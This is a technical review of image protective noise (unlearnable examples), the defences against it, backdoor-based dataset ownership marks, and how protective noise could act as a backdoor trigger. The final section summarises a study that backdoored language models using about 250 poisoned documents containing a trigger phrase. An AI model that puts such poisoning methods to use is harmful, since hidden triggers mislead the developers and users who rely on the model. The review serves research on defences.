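Adversarial training perturbs each training image to raise the model's loss and then trains the model on the result. If r is the radius, the largest change the trainer allows to any pixel, the problem is

minimise over θ the average, over all (x, y), of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], with every pixel of δ between −r and +r.

Suppose an image carries protective noise d that is no stronger than the adversarial training radius r. The perturbations allowed in training then include −d, which restores the clean image, so the worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss on the clean image. The noise therefore can't make the image easier to fit, and the model has to learn the content.

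Huang et al. reported about 85% clean accuracy after adversarial training on fully protected CIFAR-10. They note that this is ten points below ordinary training on clean data, but most of the gap comes from adversarial training itself, since Sandoval-Segura et al. reached 87.16% with it on clean images. Huang et al. also tripled the noise to 24/255 while keeping the adversarial training radius at 8/255. Training could then no longer cancel the noise completely, but accuracy was still 79%.

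In *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested eight clean-label backdoor attacks, including Turner's, Narcissus and their own, which Yang's comparison calls GenBound. They perturbed 1% of CIFAR-10, or 10% of the target class, by at most 16/255. Adversarial training with a radius of 8/255 reduced attack success rates from 23–93% to 10–15%. These rates include test images that already belong to the target class, which are a tenth of the total, so a trigger with no effect would score about 10%. At a rate of 15%, the trigger worked on about 6% of the other images.

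Adversarial training works against both unlearnable examples and backdoor poisoning, but this is weak evidence that they share a mechanism. In Sandoval-Segura's trials, it restored accuracy to between 84% and 87% for nine of eleven kinds of protective noise. The nine include error-minimising and error-maximising noise, which differed greatly as triggers, and AR noise, which a linear model can't separate. Because adversarial training works about equally well against all of these, its success can't be used to identify which of them resembles a backdoor.

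The two exceptions both contain the recoloured pixel from OPS, and accuracy stayed near 12%. That pixel changes by far more than 8/255, so the trainer's perturbation can't mask it. The *BadNets* patches are also small and strong, but Yu and Liu's group capped every trigger at 16/255, so their trials don't show whether adversarial training would also fail against small, strong patches. The cap also applied at test time, when Narcissus normally triples its trigger's strength, and a model unaffected by the pattern at 16/255 might still respond to it at 48/255.

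#### Noise designed to survive it

Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, explain the failure of ordinary error-minimising noise by looking at the loss around each image. The noise lowers the loss on the protected image itself, but a small further perturbation raises it again. Their robust noise d takes that perturbation into account:

minimise over θ the average, over all (x, y), of [ min over d of ( max over δ of L(f(x + d + δ), y) ) ].

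The noise was also computed by averaging over random transformations of each image. Without this step, the noise no longer protected the data, and accuracy under adversarial training was 89.41%.

*Stable Unlearnable Example* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests which part of this procedure helps. Computing the noise against adversarial perturbations but training the surrogate normally gave 88.28% accuracy, which is almost no protection. Training the surrogate adversarially but computing the noise without adversarial perturbations gave 37.90%, better protection than the 46.72% from using both. The robustness therefore comes from the surrogate. The paper's stable noise keeps the adversarially trained surrogate and is computed with random perturbations instead, which cut the time needed on CIFAR-10 from 22 hours to 6.

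The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. All the noise has a budget of 8/255, and the robust noise is the version designed for a radius of 4/255.

| Radius of adversarial training | Clean data | Error-minimising | Robust | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66% | 13.20% | 27.09% | 13.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.74% | 22.08% | 28.21% | 12.16% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 30.69% | 11.49% |
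| 3/255 | 90.90% | 87.71% | 35.80% | 20.91% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 48.16% | 31.92% |

These results hold only while the radius is smaller than the noise. With a radius of 8/255, Sandoval-Segura's group reached 87.07% accuracy on robust unlearnable data, as expected from the cancellation argument. The results also depend on the architecture. An adversarially trained DenseNet-121 reached 81.48% on the robust noise at 4/255, compared with 83.27% on clean data.

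Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, tried to work out how much stronger than the radius the noise has to be. They prove that noise of four times the radius can be enough to make the images and all their perturbed versions linearly separable by class, so a model could fit the data from the noise alone. In their experiments with error-minimising noise at 8/255, accuracy was about 10% at radii up to 2/255, rose to 76.53% at 6/255 and fell to 61.70% at 16/255, where the defence itself reduces accuracy.

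They present this as confirmation of the theorem, but these experiments don't meet the proof's condition that e^(−dr²/8) + e^(−d/50) ≤ 1/(2NC), where d is now the number of pixel values, N the number of images and C the number of classes. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 pixel values, 50,000 images and ten classes, the radius would have to be at least about 48/255. The exact threshold also depends on training. Zhu's group used no data augmentation, whereas Fu and colleagues used it and reached 71.43% at a radius of 2/255.

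### Augmentation and filtering

Data augmentation randomly alters training images, usually to help a model generalise. Huang and colleagues tried four augmentation methods on fully protected CIFAR-10, besides ordinary cropping and flipping.

| Augmentation | What it does | Clean accuracy, sample-wise noise | Clean accuracy, class-wise noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | Blanks out a square | 19.30% | 14.62% |
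| CutMix | Pastes in a piece of another image and mixes the labels | 22.40% | 16.19% |
| Fast AutoAugment | Changes contrast, brightness, sharpness and angle, and blanks out squares | 42.70% | 22.89% |
| Mixup | Blends two whole images and their labels | 58.51% | 17.63% |

Class-wise noise may survive Mixup better than sample-wise noise because it gives each class one fixed pattern. Blending a bird image and a ship image in equal parts also blends their noise patterns equally, and the new label is half "bird" and half "ship". The blended patterns still predict the blended label, so the shortcut survives. Sample-wise noise has no fixed pattern for each class, so blending would disturb it more. Zhao's finding that a little random noise undoes sample-wise protection also suggests that this kind of noise is easier to disrupt.

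Yu and Liu's group also tested data augmentation on their eight backdoors, though not necessarily with the same transformations. Attack success rates were between 17% and 40%, so augmentation was less effective than adversarial training, but it reduced accuracy less.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 10–15% | 83–85% |
| Data augmentation | 17–40% | 87–91% |
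| Removing high frequencies | 12–37% | 84–88% |
| Training with differential privacy | 12–18% | 75–78% |
| Scale-Up | 9–32% | 77–83% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 10–13% | 85–90% |

Differential privacy limits how much any one image can influence training and adds random noise to the updates. This limit should weaken a backdoor that depends on a few hundred images, but there is less reason to expect it to help when all 50,000 images carry protective noise and push the model in the same direction. Yu and Liu's group describes Scale-Up as unstable because it sometimes flags clean samples as poisoned.

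Frequency filtering allows a closer comparison, because researchers have used versions of it on both unlearnable and backdoored data. Kim and Sandoval-Segura used it to make models learn from CUDA data, in which each class has its own blur. They sharpened each training image with a slightly different random filter, so that images of the same class no longer shared exactly the same blur. They then kept only the lowest 30% of frequencies, which removed fine detail such as sharp edges and changes from one pixel to the next.

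Random sharpening and filtering together raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 23.25% to 78.53%, compared with 44.40% for adversarial training. Used alone, sharpening reached only 29.01% and filtering at most 37.48%. On a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, however, filtering alone raised accuracy from 2.68% to 40.84%, and adding sharpening raised it only to 43.08%.

Filtering reduced the success rate of most of the backdoors, but the reflection attack, whose trigger is a reflection, still succeeded 37% of the time. Reflections are presumably smoother than pixel-level noise, so a filter removes less of them. By the same reasoning, a filter should easily remove the single-pixel checkerboard, which has the highest frequency an image can contain. How well a filter works evidently depends on what the pattern looks like, regardless of whether it is meant to protect an image or plant a backdoor.

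Zhu and colleagues combined random crops, colour changes and greyscale conversion with adversarial noise computed on a small two-layer network, which takes less compute than full adversarial training. This raised accuracy on sample-wise error-minimising data from 10.09% to 88.01%. On error-maximising data it reached only 61.19%, compared with 84.75% for adversarial training. The defence was therefore less effective against error-maximising noise, which was also the better trigger in Huang's test. This hints at a link between resisting the defence and working as a trigger, but adversarial training recovers both kinds of data about equally well.

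### Removing a shared pattern

A defence can also try to find the noise and subtract it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues do this with orthogonal projection:

1. Train a linear classifier on the protected images. Its weights give one direction in pixel space for each class, and with class-wise noise these directions closely resemble the noise patterns.
2. Convert the directions into perpendicular ones of length 1, and collect them as the columns of a matrix Q.
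3. Replace each image x with x − QQᵀx, which removes the part of the image that lies along those directions.
4. Train the real model on the resulting images.

On CIFAR-10, this defence removes ten of 3,072 directions. It lowers accuracy on clean data by about four points, compared with seven for adversarial training.

| Training data | No defence | Adversarial training, radius 8/255 | Orthogonal projection |
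|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.37% | 87.16% | 90.16% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 14.49% | 85.56% | 89.98% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 24.56% | 85.64% | 65.17% |
| OPS (one pixel) | 15.35% | 11.77% | 87.94% |
| Error-maximising | 7.96% | 85.32% | 14.74% |
| AR | 13.77% | 84.09% | 13.03% |
| Robust error-minimising | 26.86% | 87.07% | 25.83% |

Projection almost completely undoes class-wise error-minimising noise, and it works on OPS, where adversarial training fails. It does nothing against AR, as expected, because a linear model can't separate AR noise. Its poor performance against error-maximising noise is more surprising, because a linear model can separate that noise perfectly in isolation. But the trainer has only the images with the noise already added, and a linear classifier can't easily isolate the noise from them.

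Sandoval-Segura's group did not try projection on backdoored data. Projection would probably remove Alberti's blue pixel, as it does the OPS pixel. It should do worse against a trigger on 1% of the images, because learning that trigger would help the linear classifier on very few images.

### Detecting protected data

Zhu's group use the same property to detect unlearnable datasets. In their first test, they train a very simple network on the data and measure its training accuracy. A two-layer network reached 57.33% on clean CIFAR-10 and over 97% on each of six protected versions, including one made with robust noise. They classify a dataset as protected if accuracy is above 70%.

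The second test shifts the brightness of the training images by adding or subtracting half of the full range at every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained on the shifted images is then evaluated on unshifted held-out images from the same dataset. With half the range subtracted, accuracy was 49.08% for clean images, compared with 97.85% for images with sample-wise error-minimising noise and 100% for those with class-wise noise. A constant shift preserves the differences between neighbouring pixels, and the noise consists largely of such differences.

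Both tests assess whole datasets rather than single images. With 60% of the images protected, the brightness test still flagged all five kinds of noise that Zhu's group tried. With 40% protected, class-wise error-minimising data scored 62.07% and passed as clean. A backdoor on 1% of the images would be far below the threshold.

A dataset with one fully protected class would also pass a check on a linear model's overall accuracy. A linear model reaches 46.53% on clean CIFAR-10. If birds were the protected class, and the model recognised all of them but did no better on the other nine classes, its accuracy would rise only to about 52% (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 46.53). Checking each class separately might reveal the problem, because a linear model should not recognise every bird while getting more than half of the other images wrong.

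### Clean data

Many backdoor filters rely on most images of a class being clean and the poisoned ones standing out, for example in the network's internal features. In a fully protected dataset, every image carries noise, so there is no clean majority to compare against. Dataset-level detection and orthogonal projection, by contrast, work best when the perturbation dominates the data.

A dataset with one fully protected class falls between the two. Every image in that class carries the noise, so none looks unusual beside the others, and because 90% of the dataset is clean, its overall statistics look almost normal. This is also the case in which protective noise is most likely to act as a trigger without ruining the model, as with the protected birds or the 50 people in the face recognition experiment.

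Fine-tuning depends on clean data even more directly. It reduced all eight of Yu and Liu's backdoors to between 10% and 13%, which they attribute to its clean training set. Someone who has scraped only protected images can't fine-tune this way. If they also had a clean set, they might not need the protected images, which added little in Huang's mixtures to what the model learned from the clean ones.

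Clean data also makes other defences stronger. Fu's group protected 80% of CIFAR-10 with robust noise and used adversarial training at 4/255 on the full dataset. Accuracy was 88.09%, compared with 79.41% from the clean fifth alone and 48.16% when every image was protected. The model evidently learned content from the protected images, even though the same defence worked poorly without clean ones. Part of adversarial training's success against backdoors may therefore come from the 99% of images that carried no trigger.

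### Trigger response after a repair

Most trials of defences on unlearnable data report only clean accuracy. High clean accuracy shows that the model has learned the content, but the model may still respond to the noise. In the toy model, a repair might move the weights from (0, 5) to (3, 4). Clean accuracy would then be normal, but the noise would still flip the answer. Huang's results with 80% of the images protected suggest that real networks can end up in this state.

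The defences probably differ in this respect. Orthogonal projection removes the noise before training, so the trained model should respond little to it. Filtering should have a similar effect to the extent that it catches the pattern. Adversarial training leaves the noise in the data and teaches the model to ignore changes up to the radius, so a stronger copy of the noise might still work as a trigger. Mixup probably protects least, because the noise still predicts the label throughout training. These predictions are based on how the methods work, and none of the trials above tested them.

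Testing a repaired network with the owner's exact noise could miss a response that survived the repair. In Abad and Franch's backdoor experiments, newly computed patterns often still worked on repaired networks.

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test more defences, but each covers only unlearnable examples or only backdoors. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 74.5% accuracy when a model trains adversarially on its protected images, 21.5 points below training on the original ones. The implied baseline of 96% appears to come from ordinary training. If so, part of the gap is the accuracy usually lost in adversarial training. Li and colleagues tested BAIT, their noise for pretrained models, against Cutout, CutMix, Mixup and JPEG compression. Neither their trial nor Zhao's trial of the weight-outlier penalty included backdoors.

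Kim and Sandoval-Segura ran their blur tests only on models trained on unrepaired CUDA data, so they did not measure the trigger response of a repaired model. Running the same test images through the model trained on sharpened and filtered data would show whether the repair had also removed the response to the blur.

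## Backdoor marks as data protection, and misuse of protective noise

Backdoors can also protect data. The owner of a public dataset may allow research but forbid commercial use, and may want to know whether a company trained on it anyway. One approach, called dataset ownership verification, is to plant a backdoor-like mark in the data before release, then query the suspect model and apply a statistical test to its answers.

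Backdoor marking works only if the trained model is good enough for somebody to deploy, because the owner can't query it otherwise. Unlearnable examples are instead meant to make the model fail. A marked dataset also stays useful to people who have permission to use it, whereas protective noise spoils the data for everyone.

Protective noise could also serve as an ownership mark if it covers a single class. If every bird picture in the training data carries the noise, the model should recognise new bird pictures that carry it and fail on those that don't. The owner could measure that gap in accuracy by querying the model. Adding the same noise to pictures of frogs would turn this ownership test into the trigger test described earlier.

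### Marks and the triggers they leave behind

*Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking* (2020) proposes marking data with ordinary triggers, either a *BadNets* patch or a pattern blended faintly into the image, and calls these marks harmless. Li, Bai and colleagues (2022) disagree in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* because a fixed trigger always produces the same answer, so anyone who learns it can control every model trained on the data, including those trained with permission.

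Their alternative keeps the trigger but spreads the model's predictions on triggered images across classes. In one version, they add a patch to 10% of the images and give each of them a random label. In the other, they keep the labels correct and compute a separate perturbation for each image, chosen to make a surrogate model's predictions on perturbed images both wrong and spread out.

Li, Bai and colleagues measure the spread of the model's answers with entropy, which is 0 if all triggered images of a class get the same answer and, assuming natural logarithms, 2.30 if the answers are spread evenly over ten classes. On CIFAR-10, a *BadNets* mark scored 0, the random-label version 2.25 and the correct-label version 1.26. An even spread over three or four classes would also give about 1.26, so the correct-label mark still leaves the answers partly predictable. An attacker could make the model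 fail even if the answers were completely scattered, and the researchers acknowledge that attackers could misuse their method.

To verify ownership, they take images that the suspect model classifies correctly and measure how far the trigger lowers the probability of the correct label. A paired t-test checks whether the average drop exceeds 0.25. With the correct-label version on CIFAR-10, the drop was 0.61 for a model trained on the marked data and 0.02 for an unmarked model. It was 0.19 for a model with a different mark, which is uncomfortably close to the threshold. A threshold of 0.1 might have led to a false accusation.

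Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Watermark*, avoid wrong answers altogether. Their mark makes a model succeed on images that an ordinary model gets wrong:

1. Train a network to transform images so that their true class stays the same but an ordinary model no longer recognises them.
2. Add perturbations of at most 16/255 to 10% of the training images, keeping their labels. Optimise these perturbations so that a model trained on them learns to recognise the transformed images.
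3. Query the suspect model with ordinary and transformed images. If it does almost equally well on both, conclude that it trained on the marked data.

On CIFAR-10, marked models correctly classified 90.45% of the transformed images, compared with 13% for unmarked models. Guo, Li and colleagues define the harmful degree of a mark as the share of verification images that a marked model misclassifies. It was 0.10 for their method and between 0.85 and 1.00 for seven backdoor marks. On Tiny-ImageNet, the harmful degree of their method rose to 0.42, mainly because the model also often misclassified ordinary images.

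An attacker gains little from a transformation that helps a model answer correctly. But the harmful degree covers only the transformed images, not what happens if somebody adds the faint perturbation from a marked bird image to a frog image, which is the equivalent of the trigger test for protective noise. Someone using the method could also accuse the wrong developer, because a model trained on much more varied data might recognise the transformed images without having seen the marked ones.

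### A worked ownership test

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Data Taggants*, criticise earlier tests because nobody had proved that a model not trained on the protected data would stay below the chosen threshold. A small p-value might therefore not be reliable evidence that a model was trained on that data. Their method replaces the trigger with several secret keys, each an image of random pixels paired with a randomly chosen label.

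The published dataset doesn't contain the key images. For each key, the owner selects real photographs that have the key's secret label and perturbs them by at most 16/255. Training a surrogate on the perturbed photographs then changes its weights in nearly the same direction as training on the key itself would. The owner later shows the keys to a suspect model and counts how many keys have their secret label among the model's ten most likely answers.

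ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an honest model has a 10 in 1,000 chance, or 1%, of matching a given key. With K keys and a chance q for each, the probability of at least m matches is

sum over z from m to K of [ C(K, z) · q^z · (1 − q)^(K − z) ],

where C(K, z) is the number of ways to choose z keys out of K. For ten keys and q = 0.01, this gives:

| Keys matched | Probability for an honest model |
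|---|---|
| At least 1 | 9.6% |
| At least 2 | 0.4% |
| At least 8 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| At least 9 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

Bouaziz and colleagues perturbed 0.1% of ImageNet and trained four models on the result. On average the models matched 87.5% of the keys, with a standard deviation of 5 points, which fits counts of 9, 9, 9 and 8 out of 10. Combining the probabilities of those four counts with Fisher's method gives about 10⁻⁵⁹·⁶, the value they report. Accuracy on ordinary images was 64.2%, the same as without the mark.

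That figure somewhat overstates the evidence. Fisher's method assumes independent tests, but all four models were tested on the same keys and may respond to them similarly. The owner also started with twenty keys and kept the ten that were easiest to plant, which could favour labels that any ImageNet model already tends to predict. Neither problem changes the conclusion. Even if the selection kept every key that a model not trained on the marked data would match by luck, nine matches would require at least nine among the original twenty, which has a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ for a single model.

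The larger weakness is that the owner has to guess how the other party will train. When the two sides used different data augmentation, the match rate fell to 32.5%. When the owner computed the perturbations on a ResNet-18 and the suspect model was a vision transformer, the rate was 10% or less. One match in ten is weak evidence, since almost a tenth of models not trained on the marked data would achieve it. Bouaziz and colleagues leave for future work the case where a developer mixes the marked data with other data, as usually happens with scraped images.

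An attacker could do little with a stolen key. It could make the model list a particular label for a picture of static, but static is useless for disguising a photograph. Even when the owner used the keys, the model ranked the secret label first for only one in ten.

### Locking data with a key

Owners sometimes want the data to be unlearnable for strangers and normal for paying customers. Peng and Chen (2022), in *Learnability Lock*, offer both by making the perturbation reversible. Each class y has its own weights w and offsets b, one of each for every pixel value, and the owner releases

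x′ = w · x + b.

With pixel values between 0 and 1, each weight must lie within ε/2 of 1 and each offset within ε/2 of 0, so no pixel changes by more than ε. A customer who has the key (all the weights and offsets) recovers each original pixel by computing x = (x′ − b) / w. If a pixel is 0.600, w is 1.01 and b is 0.01, the owner releases 0.616, and the customer recovers (0.616 − 0.01) / 1.01 = 0.600. Peng and Chen find the weights and offsets with the same alternating procedure that produces error-minimising noise.

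A ResNet-18 reached 91.60% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, 12.38% on the locked version and 90.66% after unlocking. After unlocking with a key made for another copy, accuracy was only 14.79%. The CIFAR-10 key contains about 61,000 numbers, compared with 154 million pixel values in the training set. Sample-wise noise would have no such compact key, because the customer would need a separate correction for every image.

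The compact key also creates a risk because it can be applied to any new image. A customer could give a frog the "ship" transformation and submit it to a model trained on the locked data. CUDA's class filters can also be applied to any image, and they strongly influenced the output of models trained on the filtered images. A model trained only on fully locked data would be too inaccurate to deploy, but when Peng and Chen locked only the birds, the model failed mainly on birds. Their main experiments measure accuracy on clean images, so they don't establish whether the key would work as a trigger in that model.

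### Who could misuse protective noise

To use protective noise as a trigger, an attacker needs a model that learned the noise from a large enough share of a class's images, a pattern that works on new images, and control of an image that the model will classify. The people who might try this differ in which of these they already have.

| | Share of the class | Reusable pattern | Control of the test image |
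|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the photographs | Up to 100% if the owner is the whole class | Already has it, if the noise is class-wise | Must alter a picture of something or someone else |
| Provider of a protection tool | Depends on how many people in the class use the tool | Can keep every user's pattern, or choose it | Must alter a picture |
| Someone who recovers the pattern | Depends on what the owner protected | Needs many protected images, or one image in both versions | Must alter a picture |

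Class-wise noise is easy to recover, as Peng and Chen also point out. Anyone with the clean original of one protected photograph can subtract it from the protected version to get the noise. Averaging works if there are many protected images. Suppose a pixel typically varies by 60 brightness levels between photographs of a class and the noise shifts it by 8. Averaging 5,000 protected images reduces the variation to 60/√5000, or about 0.8 levels, so the noise is visible when the result is compared with a similar average of clean images. With 100 images the remaining variation is 6 levels, nearly as large as the noise. Someone could use the recovered pattern to clean the training data or to attack a model that somebody else trained on that data.

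A dishonest tool provider is the more serious threat. Error-minimising noise is an inefficient trigger, but the provider could replace it with a pattern designed as a trigger, such as the checkerboard, which worked with very few CIFAR-10 images. Users would see only a faint perturbation in either case and would upload the poisoned images themselves. They might notice that the protection had failed, but only if they could test a model trained on their photographs.

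An attacker can easily control the test image when a service accepts uploaded files, but doing so is much harder when the image comes from a camera. A change of 8/255 would probably not survive printing, lighting and a lens, whereas the Post-it note in the *BadNets* demonstration was bright and solid. The attacker could strengthen the noise, but this would make it visible.

#### Face recognition

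Face recognition comes closest to meeting the first condition, because one person can protect a whole class. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues described earlier, the system identified only 16% of clean photographs of the 50 protected people but worked normally for the other 10,525. The researchers assumed that users would not have the developer's training set, so they computed the noise with photographs of 100 celebrities from another collection. They did not test whether a stranger could use the noise to impersonate a protected person.

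The same experiment suggests a limit on that attack. Many face systems turn two photographs into lists of features and accept them as the same person if the features are similar enough, rather than choosing from a list of names. Huang and colleagues found that this matching still worked well for the 50 protected people, because the network had learned to describe faces from the other 10,525. Matching failed only when they protected everybody in the training set. The chance that a same-person pair scored higher than a different-person pair then fell from 99.75% to 53.21%, where 50% is guessing.

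A system that matches features has no separate output for each person, so the noise cannot directly activate one. For impersonation to work, the noise would have to move a stranger's features towards those of the protected person, which is unlikely in a network trained mostly on clean faces.

#### Partly protected people

People who start protecting their photographs today usually have older, unprotected ones online, and the CIFAR-10 mixtures showed that protection fades quickly when clean images of the same class are available. Huang and colleagues conclude that protecting only some of a person's images keeps those images from contributing much to the model, while protecting all of them makes the person unrecognisable to it.

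The noise may still act as a trigger even when it no longer protects the images, as seems to have happened in the mixture with 80% of images protected. If someone protects most of their photographs, a system trained on them could therefore recognise that person and also respond to the noise. The experiment used thousands of images per class, spread evenly over all ten classes, so it is only a rough guide for someone with a few dozen photographs.

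Mixing data from different sources weakens the protection less if every image in the class carries the noise. Huang and colleagues made CIFAR-10 ship images unlearnable with sample-wise noise, then added them to CIFAR-100 as an extra class. The model's accuracy on clean ship images reached about 60% early in training but had collapsed by the end. Stopping training early would therefore have produced a model that partly recognised ships.

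### Models trained now

Few of these experiments used pretrained networks. Wang, Ni and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on protected versions of CIFAR-10 in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (May 2026). The network has four main blocks of layers, and they froze different blocks so that training could not change them. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

| Training data | Nothing frozen | First block frozen | First two blocks frozen | Last two blocks frozen |
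|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.40% | 95.21% | 90.54% | 93.42% |
| Error-minimising noise | 18.47% | 55.48% | 64.93% | 43.15% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 17.25% | 29.38% | 45.76% | 24.83% |
| NTGA | 11.83% | 29.34% | 67.12% | 14.57% |
| AR | 13.91% | 33.61% | 79.27% | 12.41% |

Wang and colleagues describe the "nothing frozen" results as training from scratch, although the table's caption mentions only full training without frozen layers. The earlier result from *When Priors Backfire* supports their description, since a pretrained ResNet-18 kept much more of its accuracy there.

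Freezing the early blocks weakened the protection most. The proposed explanation is that pretrained early layers respond to the structure of natural images and pass on little of the noise, so the later layers have to learn from the content. Computing the noise on a pretrained surrogate restored some protection, but the noise transferred poorly to models with different pretrained weights. Wang and colleagues therefore propose perturbations that resemble natural features in the early layers and report that these hold up better.

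These accuracies don't measure how the models respond to the noise. Pretraining could have the same effect as the clean images in the mixtures, teaching the model the content without removing its response to the noise. A model with 79% clean accuracy after training on AR data has learned much of the content but is still 11 points below its clean counterpart, so the noise is probably affecting it. Adding AR noise to its test images would show whether the model is backdoored. If the frozen layers filter out the noise at test time too, the trigger should be weak.

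#### Language models

For text, the clearest recent evidence concerns ordinary backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments a model reads). The aim was to produce a model that writes gibberish after the trigger phrase and writes normally otherwise.

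The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but not with 100. The largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. In experiments that fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In a separate experiment with a trigger that switched the output from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

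This raises doubt about describing the image results by the share of images protected. Huang and colleagues kept the size of CIFAR-10 fixed, so the number and share of protected images rose together, and their trigger test can't show which mattered. If the number matters, a large dataset might need a much smaller share than 80%.

However, there is reason to expect protective noise to behave differently. Nothing in ordinary text predicts a sudden run of gibberish, so the model can reduce its loss on the poisoned documents only by learning the trigger or memorising them. In protected photographs, the noise competes with content that the model can learn from clean images. Souly and colleagues studied backdoors without this competition, so their near-constant number of poisoned documents should not be assumed to hold for protective noise.

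Wang and colleagues describe an earlier protection method that poisons both images and text, making image–text data unlearnable by optimising the image noise jointly with "textual triggers". It would be natural to repeat the trigger test on a model trained on such data, since anyone could copy the trigger phrase into a new prompt.
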